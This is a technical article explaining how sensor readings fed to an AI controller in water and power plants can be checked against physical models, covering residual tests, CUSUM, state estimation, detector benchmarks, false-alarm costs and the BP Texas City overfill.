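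CI Fortify is voluntary, but Crowell & Moring expects it to raise the standard to which operators are held in later regulatory examinations, insurance disputes and lawsuits. A small utility could therefore face questions about a standard it could not afford to meet.

Binding rules might achieve more. Christopher found that regulated sites had about as many incidents as unregulated ones, but roughly half the financial losses and safety risks. Regulated sites may also be larger and richer, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. CISA also offers some operators "targeted assessments" of their resilience, according to Cybersecurity Dive. An assessor might find a forgotten modem, but the town would still have to pay to replace it.

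## How are sensor readings checked against a physical model?

A false reading can reach the AI even in a well-isolated plant, because it may come from a worn sensor, an insider or an infected laptop inside the plant. The sensor check therefore examines the readings themselves. An intruder who changes a reading cannot change how water, heat or electricity behaves, so a false reading will often conflict with other readings or with the commands the plant has just carried out.

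Engineers developed most of these methods to find broken equipment. *Survey and New Directions for Physics-Based Attack Detection in Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) traces them to more than four decades of research on random faults. Errors that an attacker chooses are harder to detect than random ones.

### Range and rate limits

The simplest check accepts a reading y only if it lies between fixed limits:

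lowest possible value ≤ y ≤ highest possible value

For a tank 4 metres deep, a range check rejects a level reading of 5 metres. If the sensor's scale starts at 4 milliamps, the check also rejects a signal of 0 milliamps, which usually means a broken wire.

A rate limit compares each reading with the one before:

|y now − y before| ≤ fastest possible change × time between readings

A small tank might have a floor area of 10 square metres, an inlet that supplies 0.020 cubic metres of water a second, and an outlet pump that removes 0.015. The level rises fastest when the pump is off, at 0.020 × 60 ÷ 10 = 0.12 metres a minute. In one of Urbina and colleagues' test attacks, a tank's reported level dropped instantly from 0.5 metres to 0.1, which a limit on how fast the reported level can change would catch.

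Inst Tools' *#12 PLC Best Practices* recommends an alarm when an operation takes much more or less time than it physically should, or when a value unexpectedly stops changing. The advice comes from *Secure PLC Coding Practices* (2021), a list of 20 rules for PLC programmers. Another rule on the list covers paired signals that cannot both be true, such as one showing that a valve is fully open and another showing that it is fully closed.

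These checks cost almost nothing, but a false level of 2 metres passes them all if it arrives gradually.

### Comparing duplicate sensors

A second level sensor can show that one of the two is wrong, but not which. With three sensors, the plant can take the median, the middle value, and reject any reading too far from it:

reject y if |y − median| > limit

If the sensors show 200, 201 and 240 centimetres, the median is 201 and the check rejects 240. If the faulty sensor showed 400 instead, the median would still be 201, but the average would rise by more than 50 centimetres.

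Voting fails when all the sensors have the same error. Many level sensors time the echo of a sound off the water's surface, so their readings depend on the speed of sound in air. Ahmed and Zhou give this speed as 331.45 metres a second plus 0.607 for every degree Celsius. Suppose three such sensors are set for air at 20°C, and the air warms to 30°C. If the water is 2 metres below them, all three will show a level about 3.5 centimetres too high, and voting won't reveal the error because their readings agree. A radar sensor would avoid this error because air temperature barely affects microwaves.

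It therefore helps to measure the same quantity in different ways. *Flow Fusion, Exploiting Measurement Redundancy for Smarter Allocation* (2024) compares three values for the flow from a well, which come from a physical meter, physical equations and a model trained on data. At one well, the meter was right but the equations intermittently gave flows far below the other two values, so the method flagged and removed the equations' incorrect results.

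Extra sensors cost money to buy and maintain. They also give little protection against an intruder who can alter all three readings on the same network.

### Conservation balances

Water that enters a tank must either leave it or stay there. This links the level sensor to the flow meters, which measure something different and are unlikely to fail in the same way. Ahmed and Zhou write the balance as:

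change in level per second = (inflow − outflow) ÷ floor area

With the inlet open and the pump running, the level in the example tank rises by (0.020 − 0.015) ÷ 10 = 0.0005 metres a second, or 3 centimetres a minute. If the level sensor shows a fall instead, at least one reading is false or the equipment is not behaving as the model assumes.

A plant without flow meters can sometimes estimate flows from its own commands. In Urbina and colleagues' tank, the valve and pump were either on or off, so each flow was a known constant or zero. Using commands this way also lets the check expose false ones. If an intruder keeps the pump running after the PLC has switched it off, the level will fall below the prediction.

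The plant can also compare totals over a longer period. Inst Tools' *#11 PLC Best Practices* gives the example of a tank with a metered pump, where the change in volume should equal the total flow. Over an hour, the example tank should gain 18 cubic metres and rise by 1.8 metres. A centimetre of noise in the level reading is small compared with that rise, but errors in the flow readings add up. An inflow meter that reads 1 per cent too high would add about 7 centimetres to the predicted rise.

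A leak, a stuck valve or a false flow reading could also make the balance fail, so a failed balance doesn't prove that the level sensor is at fault.

### Predicting the next reading

A balance becomes a continuous check when the plant uses it to predict each new reading. The residual, r, is the difference between the reading and the prediction, p:

r = y − p

For the example tank, the simplest prediction is the last reading plus 3 centimetres. Its weakness is that any error in the last reading carries over into the next prediction. An observer reduces this problem by keeping its own estimate of the level and correcting it only partly towards each new reading. Every minute, it makes three calculations:

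p = old estimate + 3 cm

r = y − p

new estimate = p + L × r

The number L, called the gain, determines how much the reading corrects the estimate. If the prediction is 203 centimetres, the reading is 205 and L is ½, the new estimate is 204. If L were 1, the new estimate would equal the reading, which gives the simplest prediction again. The reading would have no effect if L were 0.

In a basic observer, named after the engineer David Luenberger, engineers fix L in advance. A Kalman filter calculates it from the expected errors. For a single level, the formula is:

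L = P ÷ (P + R)

P is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the prediction's error, and R is the variance of the sensor's noise. If both have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, L is 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.5. If the sensor's noise had a standard deviation of 2 centimetres instead, L would be 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2, and the estimate would follow the sensor less closely.

An observer can also estimate unmeasured quantities, as long as they affect something that a sensor measures. Urbina and colleagues demonstrate this on a system of four water tanks.

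### How large a residual is too large?

Even a healthy sensor produces residuals, because its readings contain noise. Suppose the noise in the example tank's level sensor has a standard deviation of 1 centimetre. With the simplest prediction, the residual contains the noise of two readings, so its standard deviation is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.4 centimetres. Engineers often set the alarm limit at three standard deviations ("three sigma"), which here is about 4.2 centimetres. If the noise follows a bell curve, the residual exceeds this limit in about 0.3 per cent of readings.

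Suppose the sensor freezes at 200 centimetres while the water keeps rising by 3 centimetres a minute. Each prediction is 203, so every residual is 3 centimetres in size. That is within the limit, so the tank could overflow without setting off the alarm.

The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, deals with this by adding up small residuals. It keeps a running total, S, which starts at zero:

new S = max(0, old S + |r| − δ)

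The allowance δ stops ordinary noise from building up. It has to be larger than the average size of a residual in normal operation, which is about 1.1 centimetres for this sensor. With an allowance of 1.5 centimetres and an alarm limit of 10, the frozen sensor adds 1.5 centimetres to S every minute:

| Minute | Reading (cm) | Prediction (cm) | Size of residual (cm) | S (cm) | True level (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
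| 1 | 200 | 203 | 3 | 1.5 | 203 |
| 2 | 200 | 203 | 3 | 3.0 | 206 |
| 4 | 200 | 203 | 3 | 6.0 | 212 |
| 6 | 200 | 203 | 3 | 9.0 | 218 |
| 7 | 200 | 203 | 3 | 10.5 | 221 |

The CUSUM raises the alarm in minute 7, when the true level has risen by 21 centimetres. A lower limit would shorten the delay but produce more false alarms.

A better prediction can also shorten the time before the alarm. When L is ½ and the errors are those given above, the three-sigma limit is again 4.2 centimetres. The observer's first residual is 3 centimetres, as before, but its estimate moves only halfway back to the frozen reading. The next prediction is 204.5 centimetres, so the residual is 4.5 centimetres, which exceeds the limit and triggers the alarm in minute 2.

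The observer is also more sensitive to errors in the model. If the inflow meter reads 10 per cent too high, the predicted rise is 1.2 centimetres too large every minute. The average residual would then be 1.2 centimetres with the simplest prediction and 2.4 centimetres with the observer, so the observer would raise more false alarms.

Both tests can miss a frozen sensor when the level is changing slowly. At 1 centimetre a minute, the residual from the simplest prediction is smaller than δ, so S never grows, and the observer's residual levels off at 2 centimetres. The hourly balance would catch this fault because it would predict a rise of 60 centimetres where the sensor showed none. A rule that flags any reading without noise would catch it sooner. Running several checks with different time spans therefore makes sense.

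*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) lists other tests. One form of CUSUM keeps separate totals for positive and negative residuals. Ordinary noise is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so it largely cancels out, while a steady error builds up in one of the totals. A moving-window test adds up only the most recent residuals.

The chi-squared test combines the residuals of several sensors into one number:

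w = rᵀ Σ⁻¹ r

Here r is the list of residuals, and Σ is a table of how much each one normally varies and how they vary together. With a single sensor, w is the residual divided by its standard deviation, then squared. The frozen sensor scores (3 ÷ 1.4)², or about 4.6, which is below the 9 that corresponds to the three-sigma limit. The basic chi-squared test uses only the current residuals, so it also misses this fault.

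Urbina and colleagues found that the vast majority of earlier studies used tests without a memory. They suspect researchers preferred these tests because they are easier to analyse mathematically. In their own experiments, CUSUM, which keeps a memory of past readings, did better.

### State estimation with several meters

State estimation calculates the most likely condition of a whole system from many imperfect measurements. Grid operators, for example, use measured power flows to calculate voltage angles across the network. The same calculation can show that a meter is bad and sometimes which one it is.

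Suppose a pipe splits into two branches that carry 30 and 20 litres a second. Each branch has a meter, and a third meter measures the total of 50. The total is the sum of the branches, so there are only two unknowns and one meter is spare. *Graph-based Cyber Security Analysis of State Estimation in Smart Power Grid* (2016) gives the general rule that a system with n unknowns needs at least n meters, and that any others provide redundancy.

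Now the first meter wrongly shows 35. The branches add up to 55, but the third meter shows 50. The least-squares method looks for the branch flows, a and b, that make the sum of the squared residuals as small as possible:

(35 − a)² + (20 − b)² + (50 − a − b)²

The solution is a = 33.33 and b = 18.33, for a total of 51.67. The residuals are +1.67, +1.67 and −1.67, so the method has spread the 5-litre error evenly over the three meters.

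These residuals are large enough to reveal an error. If each meter's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, the squared residuals, each divided by 0.5², add up to about 33. Random noise alone would push that sum above 6.6 in only one check in a hundred. But when the meters are equally accurate, equal residuals cannot show which one is wrong. The readings fit true flows of 30, 20 and 50, of 35, 15 and 50, or of 35, 20 and 55 equally well. If one meter had a worse record than the others, engineers might suspect it first, but these readings would not prove that it was at fault.

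Another meter on the first branch would identify the faulty one. If it shows 30, the best estimates for the two branches become 32 and 19. The residuals are then 3 for the faulty meter, −2 for the new one, 1 for the second branch and −1 for the total. Some residuals vary more than others, so the next step is to divide each by its expected standard deviation. *Moving-Horizon State Estimation for Power Networks and Synchronous Generators* (2022) sets out this calculation. The results, in the same order, are about 7.7, 5.2, 3.2 and 3.2 in absolute value.

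The software removes the reading with the largest result and repeats the calculation. The remaining readings of 30, 20 and 50 agree exactly, so it stops. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems* (2020) describes estimating the error and subtracting it from the bad reading instead. In this example the estimated error is exactly 5, so subtracting it restores the true value of 30.

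Process plants use a similar calculation, called data reconciliation, to reduce ordinary noise. *Deconstructing Principal Component Analysis Using a Data Reconciliation Perspective* (2015) gives an example with six flows and four balance equations, so only two of the flows can vary independently. The plant should remove large errors before reconciling the remaining readings, because a large error in one reading can distort the others. In the three-meter example, reconciliation changed the second branch's reading from a correct 20 to 18.33.

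These methods work best against random errors in a few meters. *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks* (2020) notes that tests based on residuals cannot reliably detect false data that an attacker has designed to fit the equations.

### Models learned from data

Some processes are too complicated for a simple balance, so engineers fit a model to past behaviour. At a water treatment testbed in Singapore, Urbina and colleagues observed how pH responded to a pump that adds acid. They modelled the pH as falling by 0.1 per time step, starting 35 steps after the pump switched on, and rising by 0.1 per step, starting 20 steps after it switched off.

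An autoregressive model needs even less knowledge of the plant. It predicts a sensor's next value from that sensor's own past values:

next y = α₀ + α₁ × latest y + α₂ × previous y + …

A computer chooses the α values that give the smallest errors on old records. Because the model does not include commands, it may predict that the tank will keep filling after the PLC has closed the inlet. It may also miss a frozen sensor, because after a few identical readings it may predict another one, and the residual disappears. Urbina and colleagues found that models which include the commands detect attacks better.

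Neural networks can learn how the readings from dozens of sensors change together, but a network that predicts more accurately does not always detect attacks better. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (*Where Does Detection Fail?*, 2026) adapted such a network to new data from normal operation and cut its prediction error by 27.3 per cent. Whether attacks then stood out more or less depended on which normal data they used for comparison. They also found that an alarm limit set using normal data did not always keep false alarms at the intended rate.

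A learned check can make the same mistakes as the AI it protects. If both were trained on the same records, neither was trained on the kinds of flood missing from them, and both may treat a sensor's old calibration error as normal. A plain water balance avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on past data.

Ahmed and Zhou describe a different use of machine learning, which identifies each sensor by its noise. Even sensors of the same model have slightly different noise patterns because of small manufacturing differences. A classifier learns these patterns, then tests whether a set of readings came from the right sensor. It can check each sensor without relying on the others' readings being genuine. However, it needs a batch of readings first (300 in one of their experiments), so it can be slower than a CUSUM to detect an abrupt error.

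Replayed readings need a different check, because they are recordings of real readings and contain real noise. In what control engineers call active monitoring, the plant makes small, unpredictable changes to its commands and checks that the sensors respond. If the example tank's outlet pump stops for a minute, the level should rise by 12 centimetres, while a recording might still show a rise of 3. Active monitoring disturbs the process slightly, which owners may not accept, and an attacker who knows the plant and can see the commands may be able to fake the response.

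### What the AI receives after a rejection

When the check rejects a reading, either the AI needs a substitute value for its next decision or another controller has to make that decision.

The easiest substitute is the last accepted reading. This is reasonable for a short dropout in a slow process, since the level in the example tank changes by only 3 centimetres a minute. But a CUSUM alarm comes some time after a fault begins. In minute 7, the last accepted reading is the frozen 200 centimetres, so using it would keep the error that triggered the alarm.

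The software can get a better estimate from the model by taking the last reading before S began to climb and adding 3 centimetres for each minute since, which gives the correct level of 221 centimetres. But with no sensor to correct it, the estimate drifts. If the inflow meter reads 10 per cent too high, the estimate will be 72 centimetres too high after an hour. The rejected reading may also have been correct. If the tank is leaking, the model will overestimate the level, and the AI would be relying on water that is no longer there.

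Urbina and colleagues describe an earlier study of a chemical process in which the controller responded to an alarm by ignoring its sensors and estimating the state of the plant from its own commands. The researchers tested whether a false alarm could drive the pressure in a tank above its safe limit of 3,000 kilopascals. Any plant that plans to replace sensor readings with estimates should run a similar test.

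The plant should also label substitute values. An AI trained only on real measurements may perform badly on a long run of calculated ones, and its developer needs to be able to exclude them from the next set of training data.

The remaining option is to hand control to a simple, well-tested fallback controller when the AI or its inputs cannot be trusted. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to set thresholds for this handover and to ensure their safety and incident plans include ways to bypass the AI.

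A fallback controller that uses the same frozen sensor would also read 200 centimetres and might keep filling the tank. The fallback needs its own sensor, such as a float switch near the rim, or a fixed action that is safe without one. Closing the inlet, for example, prevents an overflow, but the outlet pump would then empty the tank in about 25 minutes, and stopping the pump as well would cut off the supply. An attacker who can trigger false alarms could also force the plant to stop using its AI.

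For this tank, a sensible compromise would be to use the model estimate for perhaps ten minutes and then hand over. With the faulty inflow meter, the estimate would be 12 centimetres out by then, which a tank with some spare depth could tolerate. In a power grid, the handover may have to happen within seconds.

### Where the check should run

The check is easiest to run in the SCADA system, because all the readings arrive there and its network switches can copy traffic to a monitor. But an intruder in that system could then raise the alarm limit, switch off the check or feed it recorded data.

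*Secure PLC Coding Practices* recommends keeping alarm thresholds and interlocks in the PLC and repeating there any range check that the operators' screens perform. The PLC receives readings more often than the screens do, so its totals are more accurate. A CUSUM needs only a few additions and a comparison for each reading, so even an old PLC should be able to run it. *Mitigating Timing-Based Attacks in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) puts the controller and the detector in the same program task so that an attacker cannot alter the data passing between them.

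This arrangement fails if the intruder can alter the PLC's program, as Stuxnet and the 2026 attackers did. Urbina and colleagues therefore recommend a monitor on the field network, which connects the PLC to its sensors, valves and pumps. The monitor can compare the sensors' original signals with the commands the PLC actually sends. To build one for the Singapore testbed, the researchers first had to work out an undocumented message format.

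They also found that such a monitor can detect an attack on the PLC, the sensors or the actuators (the valves and pumps) if the other two are trustworthy. If only the sensors are trustworthy, it can still detect most attacks, because the effects show up in the readings. If only the PLC or only the actuators are trustworthy, an attack could go completely unnoticed.

*Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026) proposes calculating residuals at both the plant and the control station. The plant's residuals remain reliable for finding faults when an attacker targets the control station's detection system.

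A separate device that receives readings only over its own analogue wires from the sensors would be even harder to reach from SCADA. If engineers can change the device's limits only on site, an intruder in SCADA cannot alter them. Inst Tools describes a similar arrangement, in which independent data loggers connect directly to the sensors' wiring and send their values over a separate channel for comparison with the SCADA readings.

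The checked readings must also reach the AI unaltered. If the device approves a reading of 221 centimetres but the AI takes its data from SCADA, an intruder in SCADA can change the number to 100 after the check. The device could avoid this by sending the approved values straight to the AI's server. Alternatively, the PLC could refuse new setpoints from the AI whenever the check fails or the AI's input differs from the approved value. The PLC would need a copy of that input with each setpoint, but an intruder who controlled the AI's server could falsify the copy.

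State estimation for a power grid needs readings from many substations, so it has to run centrally rather than in a single PLC. An intruder in the control centre may therefore be able to alter it. Local checks at each substation can still reject some false readings before they reach the control centre.

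## How many false readings does the check catch, and what does it cost?

On public test data, one of the best recent detectors caught between 79 and 100 per cent of attacks and raised few false alarms. But many of those attacks were crude, and an attacker who knows how the check works can do more damage. Attacks are also much rarer in a working plant than in a test, so most alarms there would be false.

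### How far can an undetected attacker push a process?

Researchers usually score a detector by the share of attacks it catches. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues showed in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (2016) that this measure can be misleading. They worked at Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), a room-sized testbed in Singapore that purifies water in six stages.

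One stage controls acidity with an acid pump, which the PLC switches on when the pH rises above 7.05 and off when it falls below 6.95. The researchers first sent the PLC a false high reading, so the pump kept running. In another attack, they made the pump ignore the command to stop and falsely reported to the PLC that it had stopped. A test of single residuals caught only the false reading. CUSUM caught both attacks and several random ones, which gave it a perfect score.

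The researchers then assumed an attacker who knows the physical model and the alarm limit, and keeps every reading just within that limit. The detection rate against such an attacker is always zero, so they measured how far the attacker could push the process per minute without raising an alarm. They compared this with the average time between false alarms, because a tighter limit restricts the attacker but also causes more false alarms.

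The pH check only delayed this attacker. Water below pH 5 would damage the plant's filters and pipes, and the attacker could reach that level in less than three minutes with a linear model and just over five with the most detailed nonlinear model. The published comparison also covers only settings that gave a false alarm at least every two minutes or so. No operator would accept that many, and a looser limit would let the attacker do more without setting off an alarm.

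The check did better on a water tank, where a simple balance predicts the level accurately. The attacker made the reported level rise more slowly than the real one, so the PLC would leave the inlet open too long. The PLC closed the inlet at a reading of 0.8 metres and the tank overflowed at 1.1, so the attacker needed an error of 0.3 metres. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each. The single-residual test allowed large spills unless its limit was so tight that false alarms became frequent. CUSUM prevented overflow at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes.

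Urbina and colleagues considered that rate tolerable, but it comes to more than eight false alarms a day from one tank. They also estimated the rate from only eight hours of normal operation, which would contain about three false alarms.

In a simulation of a power grid, the attacker controlled the equipment that regulates frequency. A model that included the controller's commands reduced the largest undetected frequency error about tenfold, compared with a model based only on past readings. A controller that corrects accumulated errors as well as current ones brought the frequency back to 60 hertz during the attack, but it gave no such lasting protection when the attacker falsified a sensor instead.

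### Results on public test data

Most later studies use recordings of staged attacks. iTrust, a research centre in Singapore, made the two best-known ones. *Knowledge-Assisted Multi-Graph Dependency Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) describes both. The SWaT recording covers 51 sensors and actuators over seven days of normal operation and four days with attacks. The Water Distribution (WADI) recording covers more than 120 sensors and actuators over 14 days of normal operation and two days with attacks.

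BATADAL (Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms) began as a contest to find attacks in hourly readings from a simulated town water network. Its organisers published the results in 2018, and researchers still use the data. A newer dataset, HAI, comes from real boiler, turbine and water-treatment equipment combined with simulated power generation.

Wolsing, Wagner and colleagues, in *GeCos Replacing Experts* (2025), used all four to test a detector called GeCo against five earlier ones. GeCo tries many simple equations on records of normal operation and keeps the one that best predicts each sensor's next reading. It then applies a CUSUM to the residuals. For the first tank at SWaT, the level in the resulting equation rises with the inflow and falls with the outflow. This is the tank's water balance, derived from data in a form that an engineer can read and correct.

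The table gives the share of attacks caught and the number of false alarms for four of the six detectors:

| Detector | SWaT (36 attacks) | WADI (14) | HAI (50) | BATADAL (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GeCo | 86%, 4 false alarms | 79%, 0 | 90%, 8 | 100%, 0 |
| SIMPLE (four basic rules) | 75%, 18 | 64%, 8 | 88%, 4 | 71%, 4 |
| Seq2SeqNN (a neural network) | 75%, 36 | 64%, 7 | 26%, 14 | 14%, 1 |
| Invariant (conditions learned from data) | 86%, 182 | 43%, 2 | 50%, 12 | 100%, 865 |

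GeCo's four false alarms at SWaT come to about one a day for the whole plant, far fewer than the CUSUM in the 2016 experiment gave for a single tank. The researchers did not count alarms within 60 seconds of an attack as false, because the effects of an attack can outlast it.

Experts also wrote 63 rules for SWaT by hand, such as one that water must be flowing when a certain valve is open. Removing duplicates and rules that raised too many false alarms left 33, which together caught 53 per cent of the attacks, with three false alarms. On this evidence, equations fitted to data can do better than a list of expert rules, probably because experts rarely have time to describe every part of a plant.

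The share of attacks caught overstates how well the check would protect an AI controller. GeCo caught 79 per cent of the attacks on WADI, but its alarm was on for only 32 per cent of the time under attack. An operator may need only one alarm to start investigating. But if the plant goes back to using a sensor as soon as its alarm stops, the AI could be using false readings for most of the attack.

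Some attacks may be too small for any such check to find. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) tests a detector that compares the plant with a running model of it. The detector scored clearly lower on WADI than on SWaT, partly because three of the 15 attack periods the paper counts in WADI (Wolsing and colleagues count 14) changed the readings by less than their normal noise.

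### Why many published scores mislead

Most studies report an F1 score between 0 and 1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged moments that were really part of an attack, and recall is the share of attack moments that the detector flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Before calculating the score, many studies apply point adjustment, which counts a whole attack as flagged if the detector flags any moment of it. As *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022) explains, the idea is that one alert may be enough for operators to react in time.

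To see the problem, take a recording of 1,000 minutes with a single attack that lasts 100 minutes. A program that ignores the sensors picks 30 minutes at random and flags them. On average, three of them fall within the attack and 27 outside it:

| | Minute by minute | With point adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Attack minutes counted as flagged | 3 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Normal minutes wrongly flagged | 27 | 27 |
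| Precision | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| Recall | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| F1 | 0.05 | 0.88 |

The program has about a 96 per cent chance of hitting the attack at least once, so it would score near 0.88 on almost every attempt. Longer attacks make a high score easier to get, because one lucky guess earns credit for more minutes.

Kim and colleagues, in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2022), found that random scores could match the best published detectors under point adjustment, and that an untrained model did about as well as existing methods even without it. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, got an F1 of 0.89 from random numbers on artificial data, then tested the metrics that researchers have since adopted in place of point adjustment. A single random run rarely came close to a real detector on any of these metrics, but on one popular metric, the best of three random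 runs came close in a quarter of the recordings. Lyu did not use the water testbeds, but the same thing could happen wherever researchers run a detector several times and publish only the best result.

A study can still reasonably give a detector credit for catching an attack once, provided that the study also counts each false alarm. By that method, the random program above caught one attack and raised about 27 false alarms, so it would not look like a good detector.

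Another weakness is that WADI has only 14 or 15 attacks, so catching one more or one fewer changes the result by about seven percentage points. If the attacks were a random sample, GeCo's 79 per cent would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 50 to 95 per cent, but researchers chose them. SIMPLE's four basic rules caught 64 to 88 per cent of the attacks in the four data sets, which suggests that many were easy to find.

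Researchers also often choose the alarm limit after seeing the test data. Lyu describes the standard method as trying a range of limits and reporting the one with the highest F1. A plant cannot do this, because it has to set its limit before an attack.

Shi and colleagues calculated an anomaly score from each detector's residuals and, using only earlier normal data, set the limit to flag 1 per cent of the training readings. On SWaT's later recording, the same limit flagged about 80 per cent of normal readings for four learned detectors, but only 1.3 per cent for GeCo. The researchers did not identify the physical cause. A plant using one of the four with that limit would have had an alarm on most of the time.

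Some recent work is stricter. *PhaseNet++* (2026) uses separate validation data to set its limit and does not use point adjustment. GeCo's developers chose two of its settings separately for each data set, which could have made their results look better than they were, but they also showed that a wide range of settings worked. With default settings, GeCo caught all five attacks on a simulated chemical plant with no false alarms.

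Published results cannot always be reproduced. Invariant's developers reported that it caught every attack on WADI, but Wolsing and colleagues found that a reproduced version caught only 43 per cent. SIMPLE's results barely changed when it was retested. Wolsing and colleagues also cite a finding that the average study in the field uses 1.3 data sets and compares its detector with 0.5 others, which leaves little chance of noticing such differences.

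### How many false alarms can operators handle?

Suppose a check tests every control loop once a minute and wrongly raises an alarm in 0.1 per cent of tests. Each loop is tested 1,440 times a day, so it produces about 1.4 false alarms a day. A plant with 200 loops gets about 290 a day, or one every five minutes.

A low percentage can therefore still mean many false alarms. The same 0.1 per cent would mean 86 false alarms a day from one loop if the check ran every second. For this reason, Urbina and colleagues prefer to report the time between false alarms. At the rate they accepted for their tank, 200 similar tanks would produce about 1,700 false alarms a day.

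Under two widely used guidelines on alarm systems, EEMUA 191 and ISA-18.2, about 150 alarms a day is acceptable for one operator and about 300 is the most one person can manage. Those figures cover every alarm the operator receives, including those for real pump failures and high tank levels. The sensor check alone would produce nearly 300 a day. Limiting it to 15 false alarms a day, a tenth of the acceptable number, would mean each loop could raise one only about every 13 days.

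There would probably be fewer separate problems than this arithmetic gives, because false alarms tend to come in groups. One disturbance can affect several loops and last for many minutes, and software can combine the resulting alarms into a single message. GeCo's result at SWaT also suggests that a whole plant can run with about one false alarm a day, though the recording lasted only a few days.

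Even a detector with a low false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. According to *System-aware contextual digital twin for ICS anomaly diagnosis* (2026), attacks take up 12 per cent of the test time in SWaT, 6 per cent in WADI and 4 per cent in HAI. Suppose a detector flags 80 per cent of attack minutes and 1 per cent of normal minutes. On SWaT, about 92 per cent of the minutes it flags would be real attacks. In a plant that is under attack for one hour a year, it would correctly flag 48 minutes and wrongly flag more than 5,000, so less than 1 per cent of the flagged minutes would be real attacks.

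Operators can deal with a false alarm faster if they can see what caused it. Wolsing and colleagues showed six engineers GeCo's alarms for three real attacks and one false alarm, along with the predicted and measured values. The engineers misread only one of the 18 real cases. Three of them recognised the false alarm, and two others said they could not find an attack. This was a small study of a simple tank, but the engineers would have had much less information from a neural network that gives one score for the whole plant.

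False alarms are more disruptive when the plant responds to them automatically. If every alarm switched the AI off for ten minutes, 290 alarms a day at random times would leave it in control for only about a seventh of the day. A plant could avoid this by replacing only the suspect reading, but then the AI would often be working with estimates.

### Sensors, models and rejected readings

Operators also have to build the physical model, which is easy for one tank and hard for a whole plant. Experts from Singapore's Public Utility Board spent months trying to derive a model of SWaT and failed, according to Wolsing and colleagues. GeCo builds the model automatically, but the number of equations it has to try grows quickly with the number of sensors. On a server running 128 processes at once, it took 15 hours for SWaT and 47 days for WADI. Engineers could shorten the search by limiting it to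 equipment that is close together, but they might miss a less obvious connection.

Most signals may not need an elaborate model. When Urbina and colleagues recorded the network traffic of a large US water utility, 91.5 per cent of the signals were constant and 3.2 per cent varied continuously. A rule that reports any change may be enough for many of the constant ones.

Extra sensors add calibration work. If a plant uses three sensors instead of one at 50 measurement points, it has 100 more to calibrate. At two hours per sensor each year, that would take 200 hours of a technician's time annually.

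The model also has to change when the plant changes. After the waterworks in the earlier example installs its larger pump, a check that estimates the outflow from the pump's on-off command would still use the old flow rate. The level would fall 10 centimetres an hour faster than predicted, and the check would wrongly flag the level sensor as faulty. A flow meter on the outlet would avoid this error, but the meter would need maintenance.

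Shi and colleagues found that automatically updating a learned model can make it worse. They recalculated the definition of normal every hour from the previous 12 hours of residuals, with a one-hour delay, and paused the updates during periods with many alarms. The updates greatly improved three detectors on WADI whose old definition no longer fitted, but made detection worse in all eight cases where the old definition still fitted.

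The worst result came from GeCo on SWaT, whose recording includes a ten-hour attack. Before the updates, a random moment under attack had an 89 per cent chance of scoring as more suspicious than a random normal moment. Afterwards the chance was 52 per cent, little better than a coin toss. The software can learn to treat a long attack as normal, so someone should confirm that the plant is healthy before the software learns from recent data.

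A correct alarm can come too late to stop an AI from acting on false readings. The frozen sensor in the earlier example set off the CUSUM only after the water had risen by 21 centimetres. A check that receives one reading an hour, as in BATADAL, cannot react between readings. Wolsing and colleagues noticed that two detectors credited with catching the first attack on WADI did so only at its end, when the plant was already returning to normal.

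The check may reject a true reading when the AI most needs it. Suppose a storm washes mud into a river and the cloudiness of the water entering a treatment works rises twentyfold in ten minutes. If the check's model was built on data from calm years, the sudden change looks like a broken sensor. The software replaces the reading with an estimate based on clear water, and the AI adds too little coagulant. A second cloudiness sensor further upstream would help, as would a rule that the AI may not reduce the dose while the reading is in doubt. It is hard to estimate how often this would happen from test recordings that contain only a few weeks of normal operation.

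### What is known from working plants

Urbina and colleagues compared tests using the recording from the US water utility, a working system with more than 100 PLCs. CUSUM again did better, and models that combined related signals did better than models of one signal. But the researchers calculated the effect of attacks from recorded data, and the published comparison covers only settings that gave a false alarm from a signal at least every 17 minutes or so. Real data is the best basis for measuring false alarms, as they point out, but researchers cannot attack a working water supply to test what the check catches.

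On 23 March 2005, an accidental explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, killed 15 people and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board's *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) describes how operators overfilled a distillation tower while its level sensor showed the liquid going down.

The tower was 52 metres tall, but the sensor covered only a 1.5-metre range near the bottom. At 9:51 a.m., the operators resumed pumping liquid in with the outlet valve closed. The sensor showed 97 per cent of its range and then fell slowly. By 1:04 p.m. it showed 78 per cent, or 2.4 metres, when the liquid was 48 metres high. Ten minutes later the tower overflowed. Flammable liquid escaped through a vent stack, and the vapour exploded at 1:20.

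A simple balance would have contradicted the sensor. At 10:10, the flow readings showed 20,000 barrels a day entering the tower and 4,100 leaving. A barrel is 0.159 cubic metres, and the tower's cross-section was about 11.3 square metres, so the predicted rise was:

(20,000 − 4,100) × 0.159 ÷ 24 ÷ 11.3 ≈ 9.3 metres an hour

The balance leaves out the equipment inside the tower and the expansion of the liquid as it warmed. Even so, it predicted a rise of about 1.5 metres in ten minutes, equal to the sensor's entire range, while the sensor showed a fall. An alarm could have sounded about three hours before the explosion. The outflow reading was also false, because almost nothing was leaving the tower, but the error was too small to hide the imbalance.

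The control system displayed inflow and outflow on different screens and did not calculate the balance between them. The startup procedure did not tell operators to calculate it either. British investigators had found the same weakness after the 1994 explosions at a Texaco plant in Milford Haven, and recommended that control systems show a summary of what enters and leaves.

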